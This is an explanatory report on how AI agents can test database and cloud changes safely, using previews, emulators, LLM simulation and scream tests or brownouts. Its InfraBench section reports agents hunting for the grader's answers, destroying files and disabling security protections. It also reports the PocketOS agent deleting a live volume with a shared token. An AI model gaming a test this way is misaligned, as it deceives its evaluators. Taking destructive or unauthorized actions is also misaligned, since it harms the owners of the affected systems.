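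Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database host, agents created 20 times more branches than people and undid changes 50 times more often. But research on branching often leaves out other users of the live system. *BranchBench* (2026), for example, tests branches that nobody else is using. The shop, however, keeps receiving orders while its agent rehearses.

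A *cloud emulator* is a program that imitates a cloud provider's services on an engineer's computer. LocalStack imitates AWS, and Microsoft's Azurite imitates Azure's storage services. The agent sends its usual requests to the emulator's address. If the agent requests a virtual machine, the emulator may record the machine's name and location without starting one.

### The column rename in a preview environment

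Suppose the online shop creates a preview for every proposed change. The preview contains the orders service with the agent's new code, the current dashboard, and a branch of the orders database with customers' personal details replaced. The agent renames `total`, places a test order and opens each page:

```
orders service   POST /orders         201 Created
orders service   GET  /orders         200 OK
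dashboard        GET  /latest-sales   200 OK
dashboard        GET  /revenue        500 column "total" does not exist
```

The agent has found the broken revenue chart without access to the dashboard's code.

The other dependents give a less reliable picture:

| Dependent | In the preview? | Result in the preview | Result in the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_summary` view | Yes, in the database branch | Works | Works |
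| Invoice script | No | No error | Stops with an error |
| Courier job | No | No error | Works |
| Monthly chart from the data warehouse | No | No error | May stop growing without an error |

Someone would have to add the invoice script to the preview and start it by hand, because it runs at night and the preview might last only an hour. The script's email would have to be turned off first.

Staging could do better if the finance team ran a copy of the script there on its normal schedule. The rename would break the copy overnight, even if the agent didn't know the script existed. But the error would probably go to the finance team, which might ignore it because it assumed staging was unreliable.

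### What copies leave out

Some omissions are deliberate. DoorDash, the food delivery company, explains that copying live data into staging would expose personal information and break its compliance rules, and that realistic substitutes are difficult to make at its scale. Each kind of omission can hide a different failure:

| What the copy lacks | A failure it could hide in the shop |
|---|---|
| Full data | The invoice script takes 20 seconds with years of payment records but finishes instantly with a small sample, so the 5-second time limit looks safe |
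| Real traffic | On the live database, the rename has to wait for a long query to finish, and new queries queue behind it |
| Rare scheduled jobs | The courier job doesn't look for `rates_de.csv` until the first of the month |
| Outside dependents | The invoice script is in another team's repository, and nobody included it |
| The same permissions | Every program in the copy logs in as an administrator, so a missing permission causes no error |
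| The same scale | The live orders service runs on several machines, and some still have the old code when the column changes its name |

A database branch can supply full data, but on its own it supplies none of the other five.

### How closely emulators match the cloud

The best measurements of how faithful copies are come from research on emulators. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, a study from 2025, sent the same requests to emulators and real services, then compared the replies and the stored data. They found differences in 94 of 255 operations:

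| Service | Emulator | Operations that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (file storage) | Azurite | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Azure Table | Azurite | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Azure Queue | Azurite | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| AWS S3 (file storage) | LocalStack | 33 of 97 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 27 of 53 (51%) |

The emulators' developers had certified 37 of the 94 as fully supported. Many differences appeared only with unusual inputs, so 37% isn't the chance that an ordinary request will behave differently.

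Mazhar and colleagues also ran the tests of ten open-source projects. Of 893 tests that used cloud services, 100 gave different results on the emulator and the real service. In 96 of these, the test passed on the emulator but failed in the cloud, which is the more dangerous case. One project, DurableTask, accounted for 79 of the 96. One of its tests deletes a storage container and then recreates it. Azurite, an emulator, deletes containers instantly, but Azure can take a while and rejects the new container until the deletion finishes.

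Some differences are harder to notice because the copy and the real system return the same reply. When asked to restore a deleted container, both Azure and Azurite report success, but Azure brings back the contents while Azurite creates an empty container.

Emulators can also omit the checks that protect dependents. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a known fault in LocalStack. AWS refuses to delete a private network that still has an internet gateway attached and returns a `DependencyViolation` error, but LocalStack allowed the deletion. An agent that rehearsed the deletion in LocalStack would have missed the error, although AWS would still have blocked the real request.

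Emulators can also lack many of the real system's operations. Bhatnagar and colleagues counted 731 operations in four AWS services and found that Moto, the software behind LocalStack, emulated 236 of them (32%). They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write an emulator from AWS's documentation. The emulator matched AWS in only 3 of 12 test sequences when the model wrote the code directly, but in 11 when the model first described each resource as a state machine, which is a list of possible states with rules for moving between them. For example, a rule might prevent a public address from being deleted while it is attached to a network interface.

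Emulators have improved since these studies. Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes agents that run tests written for AWS against an emulator and repair the emulator whenever a test fails. By August, 396 tests passed. If the emulator accepts a request that AWS would refuse, this method finds the error only if a test expects the refusal.

Moto imitates AWS's replies but not its delays or limits on the number of requests, as *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) notes. Even a perfect emulator of AWS wouldn't contain the shop's invoice script, because AWS didn't write it.

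### Testing inside production

Some companies avoid the gap between staging and production by testing in production. DoorDash began previewing changes in production after finding it hard to be confident that changes checked in staging would work the same way for real users. Tsui and Liu (2024), in slides about testing at Uber, give two reasons for testing against production: "It's reliable" and "It already exists." Staging, by contrast, requires every team to keep a second copy of its service working.

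At Uber, the new version of a service runs in an isolated sandbox. Test requests carry a label that directs them to the sandbox, while ordinary requests go to the existing version. The tests use special accounts to avoid affecting customers. The new version can therefore work with the real versions of other services, including ones its author forgot about.

This would work for the shop's package upgrade. A labelled request from the real dashboard would go to the upgraded orders service, and someone comparing the sales lists could notice the changed order. It wouldn't work for the column rename, because every program shares the database, so renaming the column for a test request would also rename it for the invoice script.

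### When a copy shares something with production

A preview can do harm if it isn't fully separate. Edmunds warns that a preview's background workers may compete with staging's workers for jobs if both use the same database. SeatGeek's system turns off a preview's background workers unless the preview has its own resources, and it can create a separate database and message queue for it.

The same mistake with a live queue would affect customers. Suppose the shop puts order confirmations in a queue and the preview connects to it. A worker in the preview, where email is turned off, could take a confirmation and mark it as done without sending it. The live workers would then skip it, and the customer would never get the message. If email were on, a copy of the invoice script could bill customers twice.

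The copy also needs its own storage and passwords. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the live volume, using a token that worked in both environments.

A copy can also compete with the live system for capacity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that agents working in one cloud account share limits on processors, network addresses and requests. If a copy takes the last free address on a network, the live system can't add a server there. The cloud provider reports the problem only when the request for the server fails, and the error may not show which other job caused it.

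Agents can also undo each other's work. In an example from Li and colleagues, one agent wants to delete a virtual machine while another wants to replace it. The agent replacing the machine deletes it first, so the other agent's delete request fails. That other agent keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement.

CloudWeaver, a proposed system, would check requests for conflicts and reserve capacity before forwarding them to the cloud provider. A simpler precaution is to rehearse in a separate cloud account that has no passwords for the live one.

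### What agents leave behind in InfraBench

A rehearsal is useful only if someone checks the right things afterwards. The *InfraBench* benchmark tests agents on disposable systems made from containers, virtual machines or physical servers. Its 12 tasks include restoring power to a server, removing a crashed machine from a database cluster and repairing degraded storage. The agent has administrator rights and usually gets 30 minutes. The researchers tested 18 combinations of agent and model, with three attempts per task and a newly built system for each attempt.

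After the agent stopped, scripts looked for side effects by checking, for example, whether existing data was intact, neighbouring machines were still reachable and the repair survived a restart. A language model also reviewed the recorded commands for seven kinds of danger, including interference with other services, but it did so after the commands had run and so couldn't block them.

The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, had an average score of 89.2% and completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly. Across all combinations, the agents did better at restoring a service than at finishing the job:

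| What the check tested | Passed |
|---|---|
| The immediate repair | 91.5% |
| Whether the repair would last | 80.9% |
| Whether the agent had cleaned up | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical.

One task was based on an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Some agents fixed the mismatch but made another machine unreachable, so users still couldn't retrieve data even though a check of the registry alone would have passed.

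The command review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In 22 of these, agents were looking for the grading system or its answers. Three others destroyed files, and two disabled security protections. Some logs were missing and the reviewers may not have examined every unflagged command, so these counts don't show that side effects were rare.

Even inspecting a system can damage it. In InfraBench, 13 of the 18 combinations had at least one attempt that included a diagnostic step that could destroy evidence. For example, some agents opened a damaged SQLite database before saving its log of recent changes, which can make SQLite discard the records needed for recovery. An agent working in a copy could have started again. InfraBench didn't give agents a copy to practise in, so it doesn't measure how much rehearsal would help.

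### Simulation by a language model

A language model can also imitate a system without running any of it. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) uses a model in place of real programming interfaces to produce training examples for agents, so nobody has to build a working environment. A rehearsal needs more reliable answers than training does, because it has to catch mistakes in one particular change.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under favourable conditions. Each model received the current state of a small system, a requested action and the code that would carry it out, then predicted the system's reply and every change to the stored data. When the action changed something, the models predicted the resulting state exactly in 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with reasoning turned on.

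Accuracy fell sharply as actions had more side effects. In a larger set of cases, the models were right 53% to 81% of the time when an action made one change, but only 1% to 6% of the time when it made five. They often left out secondary updates and sometimes invented rules. In one case, four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings for reasons such as supposedly invalid latitudes, although the code contained no such check.

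Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model can't predict the exact time a program will record when it runs. The scores therefore understate how well the models followed the code. A wrong prediction can also look right, which is a more serious problem for an agent. When an action made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases.

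A rehearsal runs the real code, so it accurately shows how every program in the copy behaves. A simulation relies on guesses about how the code behaves and what else is in the system, but it can include a program that nobody can copy, as long as someone describes it.

### Which unseen dependents each method can expose

| Method | Dependents it can expose | What that means for the shop's rename |
|---|---|---|
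| Staging | Programs that other teams run there, even if the agent doesn't know about them | Finds the invoice script if finance runs a copy on its usual schedule |
| Preview environment | Programs that start automatically with the preview | Finds the dashboard's broken chart |
| Database branch | Views, rules and other objects inside the database | Shows that the accountant's view survives, but finds neither program that breaks |
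| Cloud emulator | Links between cloud resources, if the emulator enforces them | Finds neither program |
| Simulation by a language model | Programs in the description it receives, and perhaps others it guesses | Might suggest that a finance program reads the column, but can't confirm it |

The shop could improve its previews by having each team register the programs that should start with each preview and a command that runs any scheduled jobs immediately. The agent could then test the invoice script without reading its code. But the courier job would still be missing if everyone had forgotten about the old server.

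## Switching things off to find who depends on them

Engineers sometimes switch off part of a live system to find forgotten programs that depend on it. Nobody can include a forgotten program in a copy of the system, but the program may fail noticeably when something it needs disappears from the live system. In a *scream test*, engineers switch a component off in a way they can reverse, then wait to see who complains. A *brownout* is a short, announced shutdown of a component due for removal. In *staged deprecation*, the owner announces a removal date, warns the remaining users, runs longer and longer brownouts, and finally removes the component.

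These methods can find a dependent that appears in no graph or log, but they do so by breaking it. They make sense only if a short failure does much less harm than a permanent one.

### Microsoft's idle servers

About a decade ago, Microsoft was preparing to move its internal computing to its Azure cloud and didn't want to move servers that nobody needed. Its inventory was poor, and it didn't always know who owned a server. According to Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025), engineers turned off servers with no known owner and waited for someone to object. They expected to find few unused machines, but about 15% of all machines were unused.

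The engineers had some evidence before they started the scream test. *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022) quotes an earlier account, in which average processor use was around 6% and some "frozen" servers stayed between 0% and 2% around the clock. Engineers looked up the recorded owners of the frozen servers and retired some with the owners' agreement.

The online shop's old server would have looked frozen too, because it works only a few minutes a month. If an engineer had turned it off on the 5th and heard nothing by the 25th, scrapping it would have seemed safe. Microsoft looked separately for machines that people needed only a few days a month or at busy times of the year, and set them to run only then. But its 2025 account doesn't give the length of the shutdowns, so it's hard to tell whether some of the 15% were idle only between jobs.

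A system administrator writing on Red Hat's blog describes a 30-day process for retiring machines that includes disconnecting them from the network for two weeks. The administrator sometimes had to reverse the process. Disconnecting a machine is gentler than cutting its power, because its programs keep running and an old machine might not start again after being turned off.

Microsoft now relies less on scream tests. It runs 98% of its IT resources in Azure, where usage data is easier to collect, and every six months it reviews which machines it still needs.

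### GitHub's brownouts

GitHub can't search the code of everyone who uses its programming interfaces for calls to one it wants to remove, so it has used brownouts, which are short, deliberate outages, to make those users notice.

In October 2018, GitHub announced a week-long brownout of GitHub Services, a feature that sent news of events in a repository to outside tools. In the week the brownout was due, GitHub decided it would be too disruptive and replaced it with three brownouts of increasing length (GitHub, 2018). GitHub's *Brownout Notice* (2021) describes another series that preceded the removal of a login method that put passwords or access tokens in web addresses. In 2022, GitHub planned two brownouts before removing old addresses for its Teams interface, which programs use to manage groups of users (GitHub, 2022).

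| What GitHub wanted to remove | Brownouts | Planned removal |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Services | A few hours on 7 November 2018, 24 hours on 12 December, 7 days from 7 January 2019 | 31 January 2019 |
| Passwords and tokens in web addresses | The third and last ran for 48 hours from 11 August 2021 | 8 September 2021 |
| Old Teams addresses | 12 hours on 1 March 2022, with 24 hours planned for 8 March | 15 March 2022 |

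GitHub called off the rest of the timetable for the Teams removal three days after the first brownout. According to GitHub's *Paused* (2022), measurements and feedback from the 12 hours had given the company a new understanding of the impact, and it would remove the addresses over the following months instead. GitHub was presumably already counting requests to those addresses, but a count doesn't show how much trouble a failed request causes. The announcement doesn't give the number of users affected or describe what broke.

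### Google's planned Chubby outages

Google has also run planned outages of Chubby, a service it did not plan to remove. Chubby is a lock service, which programs on different machines use to agree on things such as which of them is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006) notes that Google's developers sometimes didn't plan for high availability, because their systems often started as prototypes with little load.

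The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that users noticed. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on running large systems, describes how engineers responded by taking Chubby offline on purpose. They did this in any quarter when no real failure had pushed Chubby below its target for the share of time it should work. A target of 99.99%, for example, allows about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter.

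An outage that short can expose a service that uses Chubby constantly, and repeating it each quarter exposes new dependencies before teams have built much on them. But it would almost never expose a job that runs once a month.

When Google plans to remove an internal system, it often announces outages of increasing length in the months and weeks before. *Software Engineering at Google* explains that some teams don't know they depend on an obsolete system, even though Google has a single repository and a dependency graph. Automatic analysis is often enough to find dependencies within the code. Google also sometimes renames functions meant only for internal use, to find out who has been using them without realising it.

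### How long a shutdown has to last

Suppose a job needs a component for a moment once every *T* hours, and someone switches the component off for *d* hours at a random time. If *d* is no longer than *T*, the chance of catching the job is

P = *d* / *T*.

For a monthly job, *T* is about 720 hours, so a two-hour brownout has a 2/720 chance of catching it, or 0.28%. Ten independent brownouts of two hours catch it with probability

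1 − (1 − 2/720)¹⁰ ≈ 2.7%.

It would take about 250 two-hour brownouts, or 500 hours of downtime, to have a 50% chance of finding the dependency. A single 20-hour shutdown has a 2.8% chance, so splitting those hours into short brownouts makes each outage less disruptive but barely changes the odds.

| Length of shutdown | Monthly job | Quarterly job | Annual job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.28% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
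| 24 hours | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 23% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| 14 days | 47% | 16% | 3.8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Only a shutdown that lasts a full quarter is certain to catch a quarterly job. A test that long would be hard to justify on a component people might be using. Such a long shutdown is more practical as the last stage of a removal, when the component is off for good but nobody has deleted it yet.

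Real jobs also tend to run on fixed dates, so repeated brownouts may miss the same jobs each time. GitHub's three brownouts of GitHub Services all fell between the 7th and the 14th of a month. A monthly job that ran on the 20th would have missed all of them, and so would the shop's courier job, which runs on the 1st. For monthly jobs, the two shorter brownouts added almost nothing to the week-long one except an earlier warning. Most uses of GitHub Services probably ran much more often than monthly, so the schedule may have suited them well.

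Choosing the date deliberately works better. A 24-hour shutdown on the 1st of the month catches every job that runs that day, although these may include payroll and billing. A shutdown that covers only part of the day can miss some of them. GitHub's Teams brownout, for example, began at 14:00 UTC on 1 March, so it would have missed a job that ran at 06:00.

Some programs also retry after an error. If a job retries for *w* hours before giving up, the shutdown has to cover all of its attempts, and the chance of catching it falls to (*d* − *w*)/*T*. For example, a two-hour shutdown can't catch a job that retries for three hours.

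### Usage logs compared with shutdowns

The same arithmetic applies to a log of every use of a component. If the log covers *L* hours, the chance that it includes a job that runs every *T* hours is *L*/*T*, up to 100%. But logging can run for 90 days without breaking anything, while a shutdown of that length would break every dependent that runs in that time, so it makes sense to read logs covering at least one full cycle before switching anything off.

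An empty log is good evidence only if the log would have recorded the use. The courier job downloads the whole orders repository before each run, then opens `rates_de.csv` on its own server. The repository's access log would show a download on the 1st of each month, but not which file the job opened. A scream test on that one file could reveal the dependency if the file was unavailable on the 1st.

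Logs can also make an unneeded component look busy. A monitoring program might contact a server every minute, but if nothing else uses the server, nobody would miss it. Shutting a component down is a better way to find out whether anyone needs it.

Microsoft has combined logs and shutdowns to retire Exchange Web Services (EWS), an old interface that lets other software work with mail and calendars. It announced in 2018 that it would stop adding features to EWS, and in 2023 that it would disable it in its cloud email service in October 2026. Microsoft's *Exchange Online EWS, Your Time is Almost Up* (2026) set out the final stages:

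- From February 2026, customers could read reports on which programs used EWS, and Microsoft promised monthly summaries. It also warned that it might run scream tests. Customers who had explicitly chosen to keep EWS on would be exempt.
- In September, Microsoft would use each customer's records to fill in a list of permitted programs, unless the customer had already made one.
- From 1 October, Microsoft would block EWS for customers who hadn't opted to keep it, but their administrators could turn it back on.
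- On 1 April 2027, it will switch EWS off permanently.

According to Carius's *EWS Einstellung im M365 Admin Center*, Microsoft switched EWS off for days at a time from early 2026. The retirement still surprised some administrators in October, Redmond reported in *Exchange Web Services Enters the Final Mile* (2026). They might not have known that any of their programs used EWS.

Customers couldn't always act on the usage reports. In a comment on Microsoft's announcement, one customer wrote that the only active program in the report was Microsoft's own Office software, and asked when Microsoft would update it. Automatic lists of permitted programs may also miss a program that runs once a year if the records behind them cover less than a year.

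### Complaints that go to the wrong place

A scream test also works only if someone connects the failure to the shutdown. When Microsoft blocks EWS, a program can still log in, but its next request gets a 403 "forbidden" error. The reply includes a line explaining that EWS is disabled, but Scales (2026) points out in *What happens to Applications when EWS gets disabled* that many programs never read it.

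Some programs keep prompting for a password, so users may reset their passwords and report a login problem. Others crash or retry. Programs that keep their own copy of the mail may go on displaying old messages without showing an error, and the first complaint might be that a customer record in another system has stopped updating.

Unannounced shutdowns make this harder. Another commenter asked Microsoft whether a disruption to Apple's Mail program on 4 February had been a scream test. GitHub posts the start and end of each brownout on its status page, so engineers can at least check whether a failure coincides with one.

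The wait after a shutdown therefore has to be longer than one cycle. Suppose the shop removes the German price list on 7 December. The courier job fails on 1 January and writes an error to a log that nobody reads. If the courier company chases unpaid bills after 30 days, its complaint arrives on 31 January, almost eight weeks after the change. The complaint goes to the finance team, which has no reason to suspect a missing file in the orders repository.

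### When a trial shutdown is safe

The component has to come back quickly and intact. Stopping a server usually meets this condition, but deleting one and relying on an untested backup doesn't. Someone with the authority to restore the component also has to watch for failures while it is off, and the people affected need a way to reach that person.

The hardest condition to check is that no dependent does lasting harm when it fails. If the invoice script stops for one night, the shop can send the invoices the next day. But a program might treat a missing list as an empty one. A website might then delete the delivery options for every country without a price list, and putting the file back won't restore them. In two of the cloud failures described earlier, at Cloudflare and Google, a program similarly acted on a blank or a zero. A shutdown can also interrupt a service that is no use if it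 comes late, such as a safety alarm.

Nobody can completely rule out harm from a shutdown meant to find unknown dependents. Starting with a short shutdown at a quiet hour limits the harm to constant users, and a clear error is usually safer than an empty reply because it's harder to mistake for data.

For the column rename, expand and contract leaves the shop with an old `total` column that something may still read. Before dropping it, the agent could rename it to `total_retired` for one night and have the orders service keep filling it under that name. If the invoice script still read `total`, it would stop with an error instead of sending blank amounts. Undoing the test would mean renaming the column back and restoring the previous version of the orders service. The rename wouldn't reveal the accountant's view, which would keep working, but PostgreSQL would block the agent from dropping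 the column while the view still used it.

### What an agent would need

An agent with a terminal can already disable things before deleting them, by renaming a file, stopping a server or suspending a login. At PocketOS, detaching the volume would have taken the software down, as deletion did, but the data and backups would have survived. The benefit is smaller for a file in Git, because Git keeps deleted files in its history.

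Waiting is harder, because an agent's session often ends within hours. The time limits in InfraBench and DepBench are too short to test whether an agent would leave something disabled for a month and come back to it. Software outside the model would have to keep a record and start a new session when the time is up. For the price list, the record might look like this:

```
item:            rates_de.csv (renamed to rates_de.csv.off)
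disabled:        7 December 2026
undo:            git mv rates_de.csv.off rates_de.csv
used by:         unknown; no matches in the orders repository
delete no sooner than:  15 April 2027
complaints to:   orders team, with a copy to finance
```

The date allows for a full quarter, plus more than a month for complaints to arrive. Detecting an annual job would take a longer wait. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion is a much shorter version of the same precaution, with only a 6.7% chance of including a monthly job's run.

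For a brownout, the agent should schedule the restoration before it switches anything off, in case the session ends first.

The agent also has to receive the complaint. If finance reports that the courier hasn't been paid, someone has to link that report to the record, by searching recent changes or asking an agent to do it. Before deleting the file, the new session should check the logs and messages it can read and ask the teams that might be affected, because a lack of complaints doesn't prove that nobody needs the file.

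Agents also work fast enough to run too many of these tests at once. Google warns that an organisation can absorb only so much deprecation work at a time. If several agents each disable a dozen files and settings in the same week and someone reports that the invoices have stopped, any of those changes could be the cause. The shared record would need a limit on how many tests run at the same time, and a person should approve any test that could interrupt a live service.
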